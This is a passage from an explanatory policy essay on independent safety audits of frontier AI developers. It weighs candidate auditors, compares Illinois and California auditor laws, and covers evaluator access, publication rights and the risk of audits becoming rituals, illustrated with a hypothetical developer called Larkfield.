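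The accuracy bonus is the part least suited to AI audits. It relied on thousands of comparable measurements, which the colleges could check with the same instruments. An inspector could score AI auditors on whether they copied dates and test results correctly, but not on whether they were right that a developer "substantially complied". With only four auditors, a rule that cuts the pay of the bottom quarter would penalise one firm every year, even if all four did excellent work.

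Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest reports gave it better information to act on. Better AI audits would achieve less in a scheme like the White House accord, where nobody has the power to act on a bad report.

### Who should do the work

The main candidates have different strengths, and each would struggle with part of the job.

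| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Gathering evidence, reviewing their own work and surviving inspection | Little experience of testing models, and many other services to sell |
| Security assessors | Testing access controls, logs and defences against theft | Less practice with dangerous capabilities or release decisions |
| Technical evaluators, such as METR | Drawing out what a model can do | Small teams that depend on developers for access |
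| Government institutes | No fee from the developer, and access to classified knowledge of weapons | Exposure to political pressure |

Accounting firms would find independence harder than they might expect, because they now use and sell AI themselves. PwC announced in 2024 that it would resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to its clients. A firm in that position could probably check the dates on OpenAI's test logs honestly, but it would not look independent, because a bad report might hurt sales of a product it sells.

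Technical evaluators have a different problem because they need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers. It lists the evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, as having no company involvement. METR avoids much of the conflict of interest by not taking payment for such work, but an evaluator that wants to examine the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

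A government institute needs no fee from the company it audits, but it may not want to be an auditor. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, which is a different task from telling the public whether a company kept its promises. Developers might also be less willing to share models voluntarily with an institute that published critical audits.

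Desai argues that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, because neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Her firm would benefit from a rule requiring both, but she is probably right, as Larkfield's records illustrate. An accountant would notice that Model D's cyber test ended after its release. A security assessor might find that any engineer could edit the log's timestamps. An evaluator might see that the testers gave the model no tools, so the score meant little even though the log was genuine.

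Somebody still has to sign the report, and in a financial audit the auditor takes sole responsibility for the opinion. This prevents firms from blaming each other, but it also lets an accountant overrule a virologist on virology. For AI, the experts should be able to add a short dissent to the published report, because readers would learn more from knowing that one of two virologists disagreed than from a unanimous opinion that hid the disagreement.

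### The accord and the state laws

The signatories of the White House accord can choose any of these candidates because, as Desai complained, the text does not define an independent auditor. A signatory could keep its promise by hiring a firm that already earns ten times as much from advising it as it would from the audit. The companies' own policies do not reliably make up for this omission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

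Illinois is stricter. It bans financial interests between developer and auditor, and it forbids a large developer to make any payment depend on the audit's results. But it does not define "financial interest". A shareholding would surely count, while a consulting contract or an agreement to resell the developer's products might not. The auditor must disclose conflicts in the report, so readers may at least learn about them.

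The ban on result-dependent pay also covers only the current audit. Larkfield could pay this year's fee in full and hire a more lenient auditor next year, much as Gujarat's plants could. The audit clause does not require a developer to change auditors periodically or explain why it dismissed one, and it does not provide for anyone to inspect the auditors' work.

The competence rule, which requires experience "employing or contracting with" safety experts, is also loose. It sensibly allows mixed teams, but an accounting firm that had once hired a safety consultant for two weeks might claim to meet it.

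California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and AB 1405 became law the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January and sets requirements for these organisations' expertise. A state agency will convene working groups to write the detailed standards.

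AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which gave evidence on both bills, reports that AB 1405 bars anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit. CIO Dive says the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Legislators also considered restricting auditors whom the audited company had recently employed, and LegiList's *AB 1405* describes a 12-month period in an earlier version of the bill.

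Virginia is further behind. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. HB 797 itself imposes no duties on auditors or developers.

California will have a register of auditors, but its SB 53 does not require frontier developers to have an independent audit. Illinois, which requires the audit but has no register, could improve its system by accepting only auditors on California's register, once California's standards are good enough. Their reports could still be false, as many were in Gujarat before the experiment, even though every auditor there was certified. A register is mostly useful if an inspector regularly repeats some of the auditors' work and can remove those who get it wrong.

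Legislators could also do harm by trusting auditors too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This might happen if a law gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits before anyone knew whether the certificates meant much.

### Access and unwelcome findings

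Even an independent auditor can miss a lot if the developer controls the evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

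Developers have secrets, and an auditor's laptop with details of an unreleased model on it would be a good target for thieves. A secure room at the developer's offices solves part of this problem. Evaluators may have secrets too, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance could train its model on them. A computer that neither side controls could help prevent this.

A developer that fully used its powers under the Illinois Act to restrict note-taking, copying and removal of documents would make the audit hard to check. A quality reviewer or inspector normally works from the auditor's files, which under ISAE 3000 must let an experienced outsider understand what the auditor did and why. If the auditor's notes must stay at Larkfield, the contract should require Larkfield to keep them unchanged for several years and let the reviewer and any inspector in to read them. Larkfield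 should not be able to read the notes itself, since they would reveal what the auditor plans to check next.

State officials may also see less than the auditor, because the developer can redact both the copy it sends them and the copy it shows them on request. It can do this even though the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests. An official who wants to see the redacted text might have to go to court.

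Some developers write up outsiders' findings themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that Google DeepMind's internal experts rate the severity of what paid outside testers find and write the reports. It also says that xAI reported commissioning outside tests but did not name the testers. Both arrangements may give the developer useful information, but neither gives the public an independent report.

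An auditor therefore needs the right to publish, written into the contract before work begins. Larkfield could have two weeks to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of secrets, and the auditor would decide everything else. If they disagreed about a secret, a regulator could decide.

When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor about accounting or the scope of the audit. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would let investors and customers hear both sides, though a developer could still replace a critical auditor, as X did after its first platform audit.

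Outside researchers whom nobody hired are in a weaker position. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. It recommends a "safe harbor" that legally protects good-faith research. This would also help auditors, because developers would find it difficult to keep a published flaw out of the audit.

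### Whether audits become rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, would doubt that better rules are enough. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, he argued that auditing had spread through public life largely because it made people feel that somebody was in control. In his account, auditors tend to examine an organisation's internal controls because those are easier to audit than the quality of its work. The organisation then produces whatever records the auditors want. Staff may otherwise work as they did before, or they may start to neglect work that leaves no record. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually respond by demanding more audits.

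His criticism closely fits Gujarat's old system. Plants bought reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements, auditors reported readings within the legal limits, and the regulator made little use of the reports. It also fits some of the platform audits, in which auditors accepted documented procedures as evidence that a company had reduced its risks. A developer could easily treat a yearly safety audit the same way, keeping orderly records of sign-offs from people who had not read the test results.

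The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the AI developer, such as a new safeguard that it credited to the finding.

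That figure overstates how often companies do nothing. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without mentioning who found it, would count as not responding. Companies have reasons to stay silent, since describing a fix can help attackers and crediting a critic can be embarrassing. Many of the reports also came from academics the companies had not hired, and a company might take a finding from its own auditor more seriously.

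Still, if a developer fixes a problem without announcing it, the public cannot tell that it was fixed. Governments did little with the findings either. Casper and colleagues found some uptake in policy for 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. If neither the developer nor the government visibly responds, Power's description seems about right, however good the evaluation was.

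The Gujarat experiment is the best reply to Power's criticism. The same kind of audit, at the same kind of plant, was close to a ritual in one group but led to less pollution in the other. The results differed because of who chose and paid the auditor, whether anybody checked the readings, and a regulator that could punish. His criticism is therefore better read as a warning about badly designed audits than as a reason to have none. The same remedy is less certain to work for AI, because a pollution reading is much more objective than most of what an AI auditor has to judge.

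One inexpensive safeguard would be to require developers to respond to the auditor's recommendations, which the Illinois audit clause does not do. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit is less than fully positive has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations, or justify not doing so. AI developers could publish the same kind of response, and the next year's auditor could check whether they followed through.

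Larkfield might respond to the finding on Model D by adding a form on which managers confirm that every test has finished. An auditor who then counted the signed forms would be taking part in the ritual Power described. It would be better for the auditor to ask Larkfield to make its release software block any model with an unfinished test, and then to watch an engineer try to release a dummy model that has one.
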